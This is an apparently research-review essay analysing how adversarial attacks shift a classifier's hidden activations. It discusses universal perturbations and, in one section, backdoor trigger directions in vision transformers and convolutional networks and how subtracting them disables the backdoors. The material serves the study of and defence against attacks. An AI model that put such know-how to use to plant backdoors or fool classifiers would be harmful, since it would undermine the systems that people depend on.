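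The attack method also leaves clear traces in the pixels. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the method from an attacked image and its perturbation. The six options were PGD, two versions of Carlini–Wagner, a patch, DeepFool (which looks for the shortest way across a class boundary) and no attack. The network's accuracy was 94.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 95.7% on a reduced version of ImageNet. With the attacked image alone, its accuracy was below 60% on both.

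Souri and colleagues also found that the methods affect different parts of the attacked network, even when averaged over thousands of images. This is the best evidence against a single common mechanism, but it doesn't contradict the similarity maps, because the study measured which weights contribute to the error, and different weights can still shift a late layer in similar directions. The attacks were also untargeted, so two methods could push the same image towards different wrong classes.

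### Unrelated non-negative vectors are similar too

Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular because the positive and negative terms in their dot product mostly cancel. NMF components have no negative entries, so nothing cancels, and even unrelated components have a cosine well above zero. Mikriukov and colleagues give no baseline for this effect, and the following calculation is not theirs.

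Let u and v be independent vectors with c entries each. Every entry is the absolute value of a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which statisticians call a half-normal variable. The mean entry is σ√(2/π) and the mean squared entry is σ². Because u and v are independent, the mean product of two matching entries is 2σ²/π, so for large c

cos(u, v) ≈ (c · 2σ²/π) / (c · σ²) = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

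If we set the negative numbers to zero instead of flipping their signs, about half of the entries are zero. This halves the mean entry, to σ/√(2π), and the mean squared entry, to σ²/2. The cosine becomes

cos(u, v) ≈ (σ²/2π) / (σ²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

With 2,048 channels, the standard deviation around this value is only about 0.016. The baseline depends on how many entries are zero and whether the zeros are in the same places in both vectors. If the same half of the channels is zero in both, the cosine returns to 0.64. If only a random tenth of the entries in each vector are non-zero, it falls to about 0.06. NMF often produces components with many near-zero entries, so the right baseline for the published maps could be well below 0.32.

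Anyone who has the components can calculate the baseline directly. Shuffling the channels of one vector destroys any real correspondence with the other, and the average cosine over all possible shuffles is

c · ū · v̄ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ū and v̄ are the mean entries.

A high baseline would brighten the whole map, but it wouldn't by itself explain why two groups of 20 components stand out from the others. Still, if unrelated components already have a cosine of 0.32, then 0.5 is a modest resemblance.

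Activations that can be negative have a similar problem when they share an offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the centres of different clusters of activations was 0.30 in the vision transformer DINOv2 and 0.36 in Pythia-160m, a small language model. After centring, both averages were close to zero.

Researchers usually subtract a global mean before comparing directions in networks with non-negative features, as *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) describes. For the similarity maps, this mean would have to come from attacks on many different targets. Subtracting the mean of only the attacks on "taxi" would remove the direction they share, which the map is supposed to detect.

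The average cosine after centring is not useful evidence either. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after we subtract their mean, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. This is −0.14 for eight vectors and nearly zero for hundreds. A corrected map should therefore compare pairs of attacks with the same target to pairs with different targets. It should also keep the negative entries.

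### What the last layer requires

In ResNet50, some sharing would remain after any such correction. The study used the last block of this network, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows that only average pooling and one linear layer follow it. Let h̄ be the average of the activation vectors over the grid positions. The score of class k is then

z_k = w_k · h̄ + b_k,

where w_k is the weight vector of the class and b_k is a constant. An attack changes h̄ by d̄, the mean latent perturbation over the same positions. The constants cancel, so the lead of the target class t over the source class s changes by exactly

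(w_t − w_s) · d̄.

If the network classified the clean image correctly, the lead was negative before the attack and is positive after a successful one. So every successful attack, by any method and on any image, must move the features some distance along w_t − w_s. Replacing a picture of a fire truck with a picture of a taxi would also move them in this direction. The argument holds regardless of what, if anything, the features mean.

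Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proved this for networks with a linear last layer. They also showed that if an attacker could shift the features directly, under a suitable limit on the size of the shift, the best shift would lie exactly along w_t − w_s.

Real attackers can change only the pixels, but gradient-based attacks start from the same direction in feature space. While the source class dominates, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is w_s − w_t, so moving the features along w_t − w_s reduces the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack often uses a penalty based on the gap between the target's score and the highest score among the other classes, which has the same gradient while the source class has that highest score. Attacks differ in how they turn this direction into pixel changes, but we should expect them to agree to some extent.

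Roth and colleagues compared attacks with random noise of about the same size in pixel space. The attacks shifted the features further, and the shifts had a larger component along the difference between the adversarial and true classes' weight vectors, even though the researchers scored the noise against whichever pair of classes gave it the highest score. Their alignment measure is an inner product, so it grows with the length of the shift as well as with how closely the shift points along the weight difference.

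The requirement is weak on its own. Suppose the source class leads the target class by 10 and w_t − w_s has length 2. A successful attack then needs a component of just over 5 units along that direction. If the whole mean shift is 25 units long, its cosine with w_t − w_s is about 0.2. Two such shifts whose other parts are unrelated have a cosine of about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with each other, which is too small to notice in a similarity map. A successful patch attack on ResNet50 has to meet the same requirement as the other methods, so the requirement alone doesn't make components similar.

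### Target or source?

The direction w_t − w_s depends on the source class as much as on the target class. Suppose all weight vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. The weight vectors of "taxi", "fire truck" and "zebra" are then the corners of an equilateral triangle. Two attacks with the same target, such as "fire truck" to "taxi" and "zebra" to "taxi", have directions 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5. Two attacks with the same source, such as "fire truck" to "taxi" and "fire truck" to "zebra", also have a cosine of 0.5.

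Setting negative entries to zero can break this symmetry. Imagine three channels that respond to taxis, fire trucks and zebras respectively, and attacks that switch one channel off and another on:

| Attack | Shift | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fire truck to taxi | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Zebra to taxi | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Fire truck to zebra | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

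Before this step, the first attack has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two. Afterwards, it has a cosine of 1 with the attack that shares its target and 0 with the attack that shares its source. The directions appear to depend only on the target class because the step removed the entries that identified the source.

Real channels are less tidy. An attack can also raise a channel that counts against the source class, and this part of the shift survives. If the weights were independent normal numbers and every attack moved exactly along w_t − w_s, the symmetry would remain. The positive parts would have a cosine of

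[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π ≈ 0.61, with θ = π/3 (60°),

both for attacks with the same target and for attacks with the same source. Mikriukov and colleagues don't test how far the loss of the negative entries contributes to their conclusion about source classes.

Competition from other classes is a better reason to expect grouping by target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that a targeted attack has to raise the target's score above the scores of all other classes, not just the source's. On the way from "fire truck" to "taxi", a third class j may come to have the highest score, and the attack then has to move along w_t − w_j too. All these directions contain w_t but subtract different weight vectors, so some grouping by target is likely even if we keep the negative entries.

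### How far this applies to the other networks

The exact equation holds only for ResNet50 at the layer Mikriukov and colleagues used, because the other four networks have at least one non-linear step between the studied layer and the class scores. The table's sources are PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv3*, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.squeezenet* and, for the VGG family, the forum discussion *Why average pooling is called in vgg16 forward method?*.

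| Network | Steps after the studied layer | What remains of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Average pooling, linear layer | The mean shift must have a positive component along w_t − w_s |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Average pooling, linear layer, non-linear function, linear layer | Only the mean shift matters, but the most effective direction depends on the image |
| SqueezeNet1.1 | Linear scores at each position, negative scores set to zero, average pooling | The exact equation holds if both classes' scores are positive at every position, before and after the attack |
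| ResNet18 | One more block, average pooling, linear layer | The exact requirement applies one block later |
| VGG-11 | Pooling, flattening, fully connected layers | Different positions have different weights, so the most effective direction can vary across the image |

In any of these networks, a small latent perturbation changes the target's lead by approximately the sum over positions of g_p · d_p, where d_p is the perturbation at position p and g_p is the gradient of the lead with respect to the activations there. In ResNet50, g_p is the same for every image and position, apart from a constant factor. In the other networks g_p can vary, so two attacks can both succeed without sharing a direction.

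ResNet18 is an intermediate case. Its last block adds its input to its output, so part of a shift passes almost directly to the pooling step. VGG-11 is furthest from the simple derivation.

A large group of similar components in VGG-11 would therefore be better evidence of a real pattern than the taxi map for ResNet50. Mikriukov and colleagues report large groups in their other networks, but without the maps or a baseline we can't tell how similar the components in them are.

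### Where the attacks end up

Some attacks go much further past the class boundary than they need to. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks well beyond the point of zero training error. In such networks, the last-layer features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the averages spread out at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse.

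In one experiment, images from each CIFAR-10 class were attacked to make the network classify them as the next class. All the attacks succeeded, and the average features of the attacked images pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the clean average of the target class. The averages differed in length, though, and the features of individual attacked images were more scattered than those of clean images. Random noise of similar size in pixel space barely changed the clean pattern.

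Untargeted attacks also moved the features close to the direction of some wrong class. Su and colleagues note that this wasn't guaranteed, because the loss in an untargeted attack only pushes the features away from the true class.

If attacks generally behave this way, different methods share directions because they start and finish in the same places. The latent perturbation from "fire truck" to "taxi" would be roughly the average taxi activation minus the average fire truck activation, which we could calculate from clean images alone. But Su and colleagues mainly measured this on training images, and neural collapse is much weaker on new images. Mikriukov and colleagues used validation images, so the shifts they measured may follow the class averages less closely.

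Some of the sharing in the taxi map is unsurprising, because all three gradient-based methods begin with the same push and ResNet50's last layer requires some movement along w_t − w_s. The two components that recur across pictures as different as zebras and oranges are more surprising, since one direction would be enough to meet this requirement. This may be a real discovery, but one of the two components could also appear in attacks on every other target.

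We could check this for ResNet50 with the original activations alone. We could remove the part of each mean shift that lies along w_t − w_s, keep the negative entries, and compare what remains across several target classes. If the remainders were still more alike for attacks with the same target than for attacks with different targets, the attacks would share something that the last layer doesn't require. Otherwise, the target-specific direction would mostly reflect the weights of the taxi class.

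## Can a shift along one direction replace an attack?

If attacks with the same target share a direction, the simplest explanation is that each of them adds roughly the same vector to whatever activations the image already has:

f_L(x + δ) ≈ f_L(x) + v_t.

Under what we call the translation account, the vector v_t depends on the target class t but not on the image x. Mikriukov and colleagues tested a version of this account and concluded that a shift along the one or two most prominent components can replace an attack. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because they took the length of every shift from an attack on the same image.

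The translation account goes further than a global linear decomposition, in which one image could move 10 units along a direction and another 10 units the opposite way. Under the translation account, both would move about equally far in the same direction. This leads to four predictions:

- A vector computed from some images also moves other images into the target class.
- Its effect on the class scores grows steadily with its length.
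- If v_t is a sum of components, their separate effects add up to the effect of v_t.
- Subtracting v_t from the activations of an attacked image restores the original class.

If all attacks with the same target shifted the latent features by exactly the same vector, PCA with centring would find no variance among the perturbations. Mikriukov and colleagues needed dozens of components to explain half of the variance, so these components describe departures from a single shared shift. Such a shift can still approximately replace the attacks if these departures have little effect on the output.

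### The interpolation test

Mikriukov and colleagues started with the activations of a clean image and added a fraction γ of its latent perturbation d. They passed the result, f_L(x) + γd, through the rest of the network and recorded its confidence in the source and target classes. The activations are clean at γ = 0 and fully attacked at γ = 1.

They then repeated this with only the part of d that lies along one of three NMF components. If m is the component's unit vector, that part is (d · m)m. For example, when d · m is 4, γ = 0.5 moves the activations 2 units along m.

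The published curves show average confidences for attacks meant to turn "pickup truck" into "banana", using all four attack methods on three of the five networks. Mikriukov and colleagues report similar behaviour for the other networks and class pairs.

With the full perturbation from PGD or the basic iterative method, confidence in the target class was close to 1 at γ = 1 and stayed there for larger γ. With Carlini–Wagner, it was lower at γ = 1 but kept rising as γ increased. Patches behaved much like Carlini–Wagner, except that in some cases, such as VGG-11, confidence fell again at large γ.

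One or two of the three NMF components usually raised confidence in the target class and lowered it in the source class, though more slowly than the full perturbation. The third usually raised confidence in the source class. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this may be because they set negative values to zero before running NMF. Suppose the source class is "pickup truck", and an attack raises one channel that supports it by 1 and lowers another by 3. Overall, this counts against "pickup truck", but NMF receives only the increase, so a component built from it pushes towards "pickup truck".

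PCA components behaved similarly but had weaker effects.

### What the curves can't show

The experiment computed the projection (d · m)m separately for each image and grid position, so it never applied one fixed vector to different images. In ResNet50, each image has 49 shift lengths, all taken from the attack, and the images share only the direction m. We would therefore have to run the attack before we could use such a shift in its place. Mikriukov and colleagues also don't describe holding out any images when they found the components.

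In ResNet50, the steady growth follows from the architecture. The steps after the studied layer are linear, so every class score changes in proportion to γ, whichever direction we choose.

It is also unsurprising that some component helps the attack. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the parts of d along them add up to d, so in ResNet50 their effects on the target's lead add up to the effect of the whole attack. If the attack raises the lead, at least one part must raise it too. The part of d along a random direction has, on average, exactly 1/c of the full effect, where c is the number of channels, or about 0.05% for 2,048 channels. The NMF components evidently have a much larger effect, which is a real result. But they have no negative entries, so random non-negative directions would be a fairer comparison, and the study includes no random directions.

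The confidence curves also make it hard to judge how much of the attack a component reproduces. With only two classes, confidence in the target is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)). Suppose the full attack moves the lead from −10 to +10:

| Share of the attack's effect on the lead | Final lead | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | +2 | 88% |
| 100% | +10 | Over 99.9% |

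A component with 60% of the effect thus looks like a success and one with 40% like a failure. Class scores would show the difference more accurately. Mikriukov and colleagues call a component successful if it raises confidence in the target class and lowers it in the source class, and they don't report how many images changed class.

They also applied each component on its own, so they did not test whether the effects add up. For NMF components, adding the projections would count some movement twice. If two components are 60° apart and d is 4 units along the first, the projections are 4 units along the first and 2 along the second. Their sum extends 5 units in the first direction, compared with 4 for the attack itself.

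Steady growth would be more interesting in networks with non-linear steps after the shift, because there it isn't guaranteed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that as activations in an early layer of GPT-2 were moved gradually towards other points, the output barely changed at first and then changed sharply.

### Large components with no effect

The length of a component doesn't tell us how much it contributes to the attack. Consider a layer with two channels, in which the target's lead over the source is h₁ − h₂ plus a constant. Let the latent perturbation of each image be

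a·(1, 1) + b·(1, −1),

where a and b vary independently among images and a has nine times the variance of b. PCA then ranks (1, 1) first, with 90% of the variance. But the attack changes the lead by (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, so a has no influence on it. Moving an image any distance along (1, 1) raises both scores equally, while the direction with 10% of the variance produces the whole effect. Centring is not the cause here, as it was in the earlier three-channel example. PCA just doesn't use the class scores.

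Real classifiers have many such directions. ResNet50 has 1,000 classes, and its confidences depend only on the 999 independent differences between their scores. The averaged features have 2,048 dimensions, so movement along at least 1,049 independent directions has no effect on any confidence. A latent perturbation could have most of its variance in these directions.

PCA components may have had weaker effects than NMF components partly because centring removes any push that all the perturbations share.

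In language models, a direction that separates two groups well may also have little influence on the output. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best separated the groups was the least effective one to remove. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) reports that two vectors meant to represent the same change can need different lengths to change the class, depending on how they were computed.

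### Adding and removing

A component is sufficient if adding it to clean activations produces the target class. It is necessary if removing it from attacked activations prevents the misclassification. The interpolation test only adds components, so it provides no evidence about necessity.

Suppose an attack has two components and each raises the target's lead by 2. If the lead starts at −1, either component alone raises it to +1, so the attack works without the other. If the lead starts at −3, both are necessary, because one alone raises it only to −1. Mikriukov and colleagues often found two components that each raised confidence in the target, so removing one of them might not undo the attack.

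We can remove a direction by subtracting a fixed vector or by projecting the direction out, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) writes as x − r(r · x) for a unit vector r. Projection also removes whatever the clean image had in that direction. Activations at the ResNet50 layer are never negative, so a clean activation vector can have a substantial part along a non-negative NMF component, and projecting that component out could make the network misclassify clean images.

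Restoring an attacked image's original class doesn't prove that we have removed what the attack added. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes correcting attacked images by attacking them a second time. In some cases, the second perturbation restored the original class even though it was nearly perpendicular to the first. An attacked image may lie in a narrow region of the wrong class, with the original class on several sides.

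Adding a vector has the same limitation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to write down an intermediate state after each step of a task. In one version, editing 16 dimensions of the activations made the model continue from a different state in 80% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Adding a vector built by a standard steering method also produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases. Yet at most 13.4% of that vector's energy lay in those 16 dimensions, so the two methods changed the activations in largely different ways.

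### A shared shift or a shared destination?

Attacks on different images could also look alike because they end in the same place, as the results of Su and colleagues suggest. If μ_t is the clean average of the target class and every attack ended there, the latent perturbation would be

μ_t − f_L(x),

which differs for every image. The two accounts predict different things about the attacked activations. A pure translation preserves all differences between images, while a shared destination erases them.

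Within one source class, a shift along one direction and an attack can be hard to tell apart. Under neural collapse, the clean features of the source class all lie close to their average μ_s, so every attack from that class to a target class with average μ_t would need almost the same shift, μ_t − μ_s. *FG-UAP* (2022) uses this clustering to explain how a single pixel pattern can fool a network on many images of a class. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had earlier reported pixel patterns that work on most natural images. But a pattern that works on many images can still shift the activations differently in each one.

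Changing the source class separates the two accounts. Assume idealised class averages of equal length and at equal angles, with each class's weight vector parallel to its average and no constants in the scores. Take the shift from "fire truck" to "taxi", multiply it by γ and add it to a zebra:

μ_zebra + γ(μ_taxi − μ_fire truck).

The "zebra" score doesn't change, because the zebra average makes the same angle with the taxi and fire-truck averages. The "taxi" score rises and equals the "zebra" score at γ = 1. A fire truck crosses into "taxi" at γ = 0.5, because the "fire truck" score falls as the "taxi" score rises. If the destination account were right, the full fire-truck vector would leave zebras on the boundary with "taxi". A vector that moved zebras and fire trucks into "taxi" equally well would support the translation account.

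Adding the same vector to every feature in a tight cluster would leave the cluster equally tight, but the attacks that Su and colleagues studied scattered the features. So even under neural collapse, part of the shift an attack causes depends on the image.

### An experiment that would test the account

With the activations from the 2024 study, we could compute an average latent perturbation v_taxi from attacks on half of the fire trucks and garbage trucks. We would then add this fixed vector to the clean activations of the other half, and to zebras and oranges, which played no part in its calculation. At several lengths, we would record all the class scores and the proportion of images classified as taxis. The test also needs control vectors of the same length:

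| Control vector | What it would mean if it worked as well as v_taxi |
|---|---|
| A random direction | Any large shift moves images into "taxi" |
| The difference between two unrelated clean images | Ordinary variation in the layer is enough |
| Average clean taxi minus average clean fire truck | The attack uses the natural difference between the classes |
| The average shift of attacks on another target | The direction is not specific to taxis |

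A random direction is a very weak control in ResNet50, whose feature space has 2,048 dimensions. If w_t − w_s has length 2, a random shift of 25 units typically changes the target's score relative to the source's by about 25 × 2/√2,048 ≈ 1.1. Overcoming a source-class lead of 10 would require a change about nine standard deviations from the average.

Differences between real activations are a more demanding control, because they follow the directions in which the layer normally varies. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats them as its strictest one. Both activations should come from images other than the one being perturbed, because a vector from the current activation to another one also subtracts the current activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points this out and reports that such vectors changed the output more than differences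 between two unrelated activations did.

For an image classifier, the useful measure of a shift's success is how often the classifier assigns the image to the chosen target class. The size of the change in the output is not a good measure. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) compared a vector meant to make GPT-2-XL angrier with a random vector of the same length, and the random one changed the output more.

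v_taxi should also be about as long as the shifts the attacks produce. Shih and colleagues tested fixed steering vectors on 64 new prompts in each of two language models. The vectors produced 54% of a reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change in activations. At the natural length, they had little effect. Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length, while Llama responded mainly to the one built for the task.

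To test removal, we would subtract v_taxi from the activations of new attacked images and count how many return to their original class, again with controls. Removal can also harm clean images, so we would measure accuracy on those too. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) measures clean accuracy and attack success across removal strengths for attacks that place misleading text in a picture. Its control is an equally large set of other connections in the network.

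### Fixed vectors in backdoored networks

No published study appears to have run this whole experiment on ordinary attacks, but two have tried fixed vectors on backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that a hidden pattern, called the trigger, makes the network choose a particular class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) took 33 vision transformers with working backdoors, averaged the difference in activations between training images with and without the trigger, and used this average as a fixed vector on test images.

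| Intervention | Images sent to the target class | Triggered images given their true class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% of triggered images | 2.1% |
| Fixed vector at all image positions | 93.7% of clean images, when added | 53.8%, when subtracted |
| Fixed vector at the summary token only | 67.6% of clean images, when added | 21.3%, when subtracted |
| Direction removed from the weights | 6.7% of triggered images | 64.7% |

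These transformers read out the class from the summary token. Removing the direction from the weights only lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.8% to 82.0%. So one vector was nearly enough to trigger the backdoor, and its direction was necessary in almost every network. The main results don't include random vectors of the same length for comparison, and Karayalçin and colleagues chose the layer by looking for the largest jump in the vector's effect.

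Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, subtracted an average trigger vector at five depths in convolutional networks. In 10 of 21 combinations of network, dataset and backdoor, subtracting it at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. Some of this success is automatic because the first convolution is linear. A fixed pattern added to every image changes that layer's output by the same amount each time, so subtracting the average there removes the pattern. This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary attacks, which compute a different pattern for each image.

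WaNet, a backdoor that warps the image, is a better comparison because its pixel changes depend on the image. In one ResNet18, subtracting the average vector gave 13% and 7% accuracy at the first two depths, 90% at the third and 60% at the last. A shift can therefore become consistent partway through a network even if the pixel changes vary. Because accuracy fell at the last depth, testing a single late layer, as Mikriukov and colleagues did, could miss a shift that works earlier.

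Karayalçin and colleagues also compared backdoor directions with PGD attacks on clean images. They didn't choose a target class for these attacks, but some images ended up in the backdoor's target class. For a backdoor called BPP, which slightly alters the image's colours, the latent perturbations of those images had an average cosine of 0.80 with the backdoor direction in layer 9 of one network, compared with 0.21 for images that ended up in other classes. For BadNets, which uses a visible patch, the averages were 0.05 and −0.05. PGD can shift many images along one fixed direction when training has created a suitable one, but it can also reach the backdoor's target class without following the backdoor direction.

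## Are a few directions the only ones that fool a network?

Even if one direction in a layer could replace an attack, other directions might work too. Blocking the known directions stops an attacker only if no others exist, and that doesn't follow from a few directions being enough. Most of the evidence comes from input space, where a direction is a pattern of pixel changes and the attacker must keep its length under a set limit. There, a few directions are enough to fool many networks, though they require larger changes. Many other directions also work once the limit is raised slightly.

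### One pattern for most images

A universal perturbation is a single pixel pattern that changes the predicted class of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built theirs by going through 10,000 ImageNet images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's class, their algorithm found the smallest extra change that did, added it to the pattern, and projected the result back to the allowed size.

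"Universal adversarial perturbations" attacked six networks of the time, from CaffeNet to ResNet-152, with patterns that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255 (an L∞ limit). The fooling rate, the percentage of the 50,000 validation pictures whose predicted class changed, was between 78% and 94%, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, one for every two classes, still had a fooling rate above 30%.

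These patterns are not unique, since going through the pictures in a different order produced a different pattern. Among five patterns made this way for GoogLeNet, no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Their effects may be more alike than their pixels, because universal patterns made the network assign most pictures to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of input space.

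A universal pattern is also much longer than an attack on a single picture has to be. Under an L2 limit of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average picture, the pattern for CaffeNet fooled 85% of the validation pictures. A random pattern would need a length of about 20,000. That estimate relies on a rule that random perturbations must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial one, where n is the number of pixel values. Since n is about 150,000, the smallest adversarial perturbation for a typical picture is about 50 units long. Using the same direction for most pictures therefore takes a perturbation about 40 times as long as choosing a direction for each.

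### Why one pattern can work

The smallest adversarial perturbation of a picture meets the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal near that picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled these normals to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and computed its singular values, which amounts to PCA without centring. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, unlike those of random unit vectors. The normals near different pictures are therefore partly aligned.

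They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole input space.

We can't infer from the 38% fooling rate how much of the normals lies within those 100 dimensions. For a rough calculation, suppose the boundary is flat and 50 units away from every picture, and all normals lie entirely within the 100 dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 from those dimensions then has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any given normal. It crosses the boundary if that component exceeds 50 in the right direction, which happens for about 40% of pictures. If only a quarter of each normal's squared length lay within the 100 dimensions, the figure would still be about 30%. Under the same assumptions about the boundary, random vectors from the whole space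 would have a fooling rate of almost zero, but the measured rate was 10%. Distances to the boundary must therefore vary a lot between pictures, and the close match between 40% and 38% may be a coincidence.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of the argument in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. If the boundary is locally flat and all its normals lie close to one m-dimensional subspace, some vector with a length of order √m times the distance to the boundary fools the network on most images. They count an image as fooled if either adding or subtracting the vector changes its class. In a linear classifier with C classes, every normal is a difference between two weight vectors, so m is at most C − 1.

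This explanation fits deep networks less well. Their boundary normals lie close to a subspace, but that subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes, so the pattern the explanation guarantees is too long to account for the short ones that exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore added a second explanation, based on curvature. If the boundary bends towards many images along the same directions, a step in one of those directions crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary.

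*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out two limits of this account. The geometry works equally well for negative curvature if we start from the other side of the boundary, and the argument assumes that the directions are largely shared between images. Curvature can explain why a small step along a shared direction fools the network, but not why images share that direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point, and the average tended to be negative in ordinarily trained networks. The boundary may still bend towards the images along some shared directions, but it doesn't do so in general.

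### From the pixels to a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for universal patterns through their effect on a hidden layer. For a small pixel change δ, the latent perturbation of image x_j is approximately J(x_j)δ, with J the layer's matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian. They searched for the one δ of a given size that maximises

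Σ_j ‖J(x_j)δ‖_q^q

over a batch of images. If we measure both pixels and activations by Euclidean length, the answer is the leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of each other. Khrulkov and Oseledets used an L∞ limit for the pixels and q = 10 for the activations, which requires a generalised version of the same calculation.

With 64 images and an L∞ limit of 10, the best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation pictures, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With only 16 images, they still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. The method never uses the class scores, so moving a layer's activations a long way is often enough to change the class.

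The length of the movement doesn't reliably predict the fooling rate, though. In VGG-19, the pattern for an early pooling layer had a singular value of 785 and fooled 60% of pictures, while the pattern for a later convolutional layer had a singular value of 3,064 and fooled 52%. Differences in scale between layers may explain part of this mismatch.

Later methods need even less information. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes several that use no labels and some that use no dataset, only properties of the network.

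### When a small subspace is enough

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) derived conditions under which an attacker can succeed using only perturbations in a low-dimensional subspace V. They consider two-class classifiers, where the sign of a score f(x) decides the class. The conditions depend on how much of the gradient of f lies in V. They call V viable if, for all but a fraction κ of images, the gradient, once scaled to length 1, has a projection onto V of length at least α.

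If the gradient is also strong enough and doesn't change too quickly between nearby points, the fooling rate of V with an L2 budget of ε is at least

P(margin ≤ ᾱε) − κ − γ.

The margin, f(x) divided by the length of the gradient, is roughly the distance to the boundary. The factor ᾱ is at most 1 and increases with α, and γ is the fraction of images with a weak gradient. So an attacker limited to V does about as well as an unrestricted attacker with a smaller budget, except on the images counted in κ and γ.

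Stacking gradients from many images yields a viable subspace if they have enough in common. Take the covariance matrix of the gradient directions, let V contain its first k eigenvectors, and let s be the sum of their eigenvalues. Each gradient direction has length 1, so on average at most 1 − s of its squared length lies outside V. Few images can then be far above that average. The fraction of images with less than α inside V is at most

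(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this bound is 13%, so V contains at least half of the gradient's length for at least 87% of images.

Centring causes a problem here, as it did for PCA. In their experiments, Dohmatob and colleagues subtracted the mean gradient direction before computing the eigenvectors. A linear classifier with two classes has the same gradient direction for every image, so subtracting the mean makes all the eigenvalues zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even though that direction is the best attack on every image. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses a related method to attack neural networks that decode noisy transmissions, but keeps the mean by using the second-moment matrix of the gradients.

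Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on small networks, including one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights, and every measured fooling rate was above the bound. For most classifiers, though, the theory gives only lower bounds on the fooling rate, so perturbations from subspaces other than the ones it identifies may also fool the network.

### Does the number of classes limit the directions?

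Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. Their proof starts from a different Jacobian J(x), with one row per class, which holds the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels. For a small δ, the scores change by J(x)δ. Let y be the correct class, k the runner-up and m the gap between their scores. The shortest δ that closes the gap is

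δ* = m·w/‖w‖², with w = J_k(x) − J_y(x).

It combines two rows of J, so it lies in the row space of J, which has at most C dimensions and also contains the loss gradient at x. For the usual cross-entropy loss, that gradient is a weighted sum of the rows with weights that add up to zero, so it lies in a subspace of at most C − 1 dimensions.

This space changes from image to image, so the spaces for many images can together span more dimensions than any one of them. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the lead of the first is |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which a small network can compute exactly. The gradient of the lead is (1, 1) where both inputs are positive and (1, −1) where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative. Each gradient spans one dimension, but the two are perpendicular, so together they span the whole plane. If we replace |x₁| + |x₂| with the same sum over n inputs, the gradient still spans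 one dimension at any point where no input is zero, but the gradients across all such points span n dimensions. In real networks, as we saw, the normals near different images typically span more dimensions than there are classes.

L∞ attacks also leave the row space by taking signs, and they can leave it in many directions. Suppose the row space is a plane spanned by two vectors with 150,528 entries each. As we rotate a vector within this plane, each entry changes sign at a different angle. Each change flips the sign pattern at a single pixel value, so over half a turn the patterns span all 150,528 dimensions. An actual attack takes far fewer steps and explores far fewer dimensions, but the number of classes no longer limits how many it can reach.

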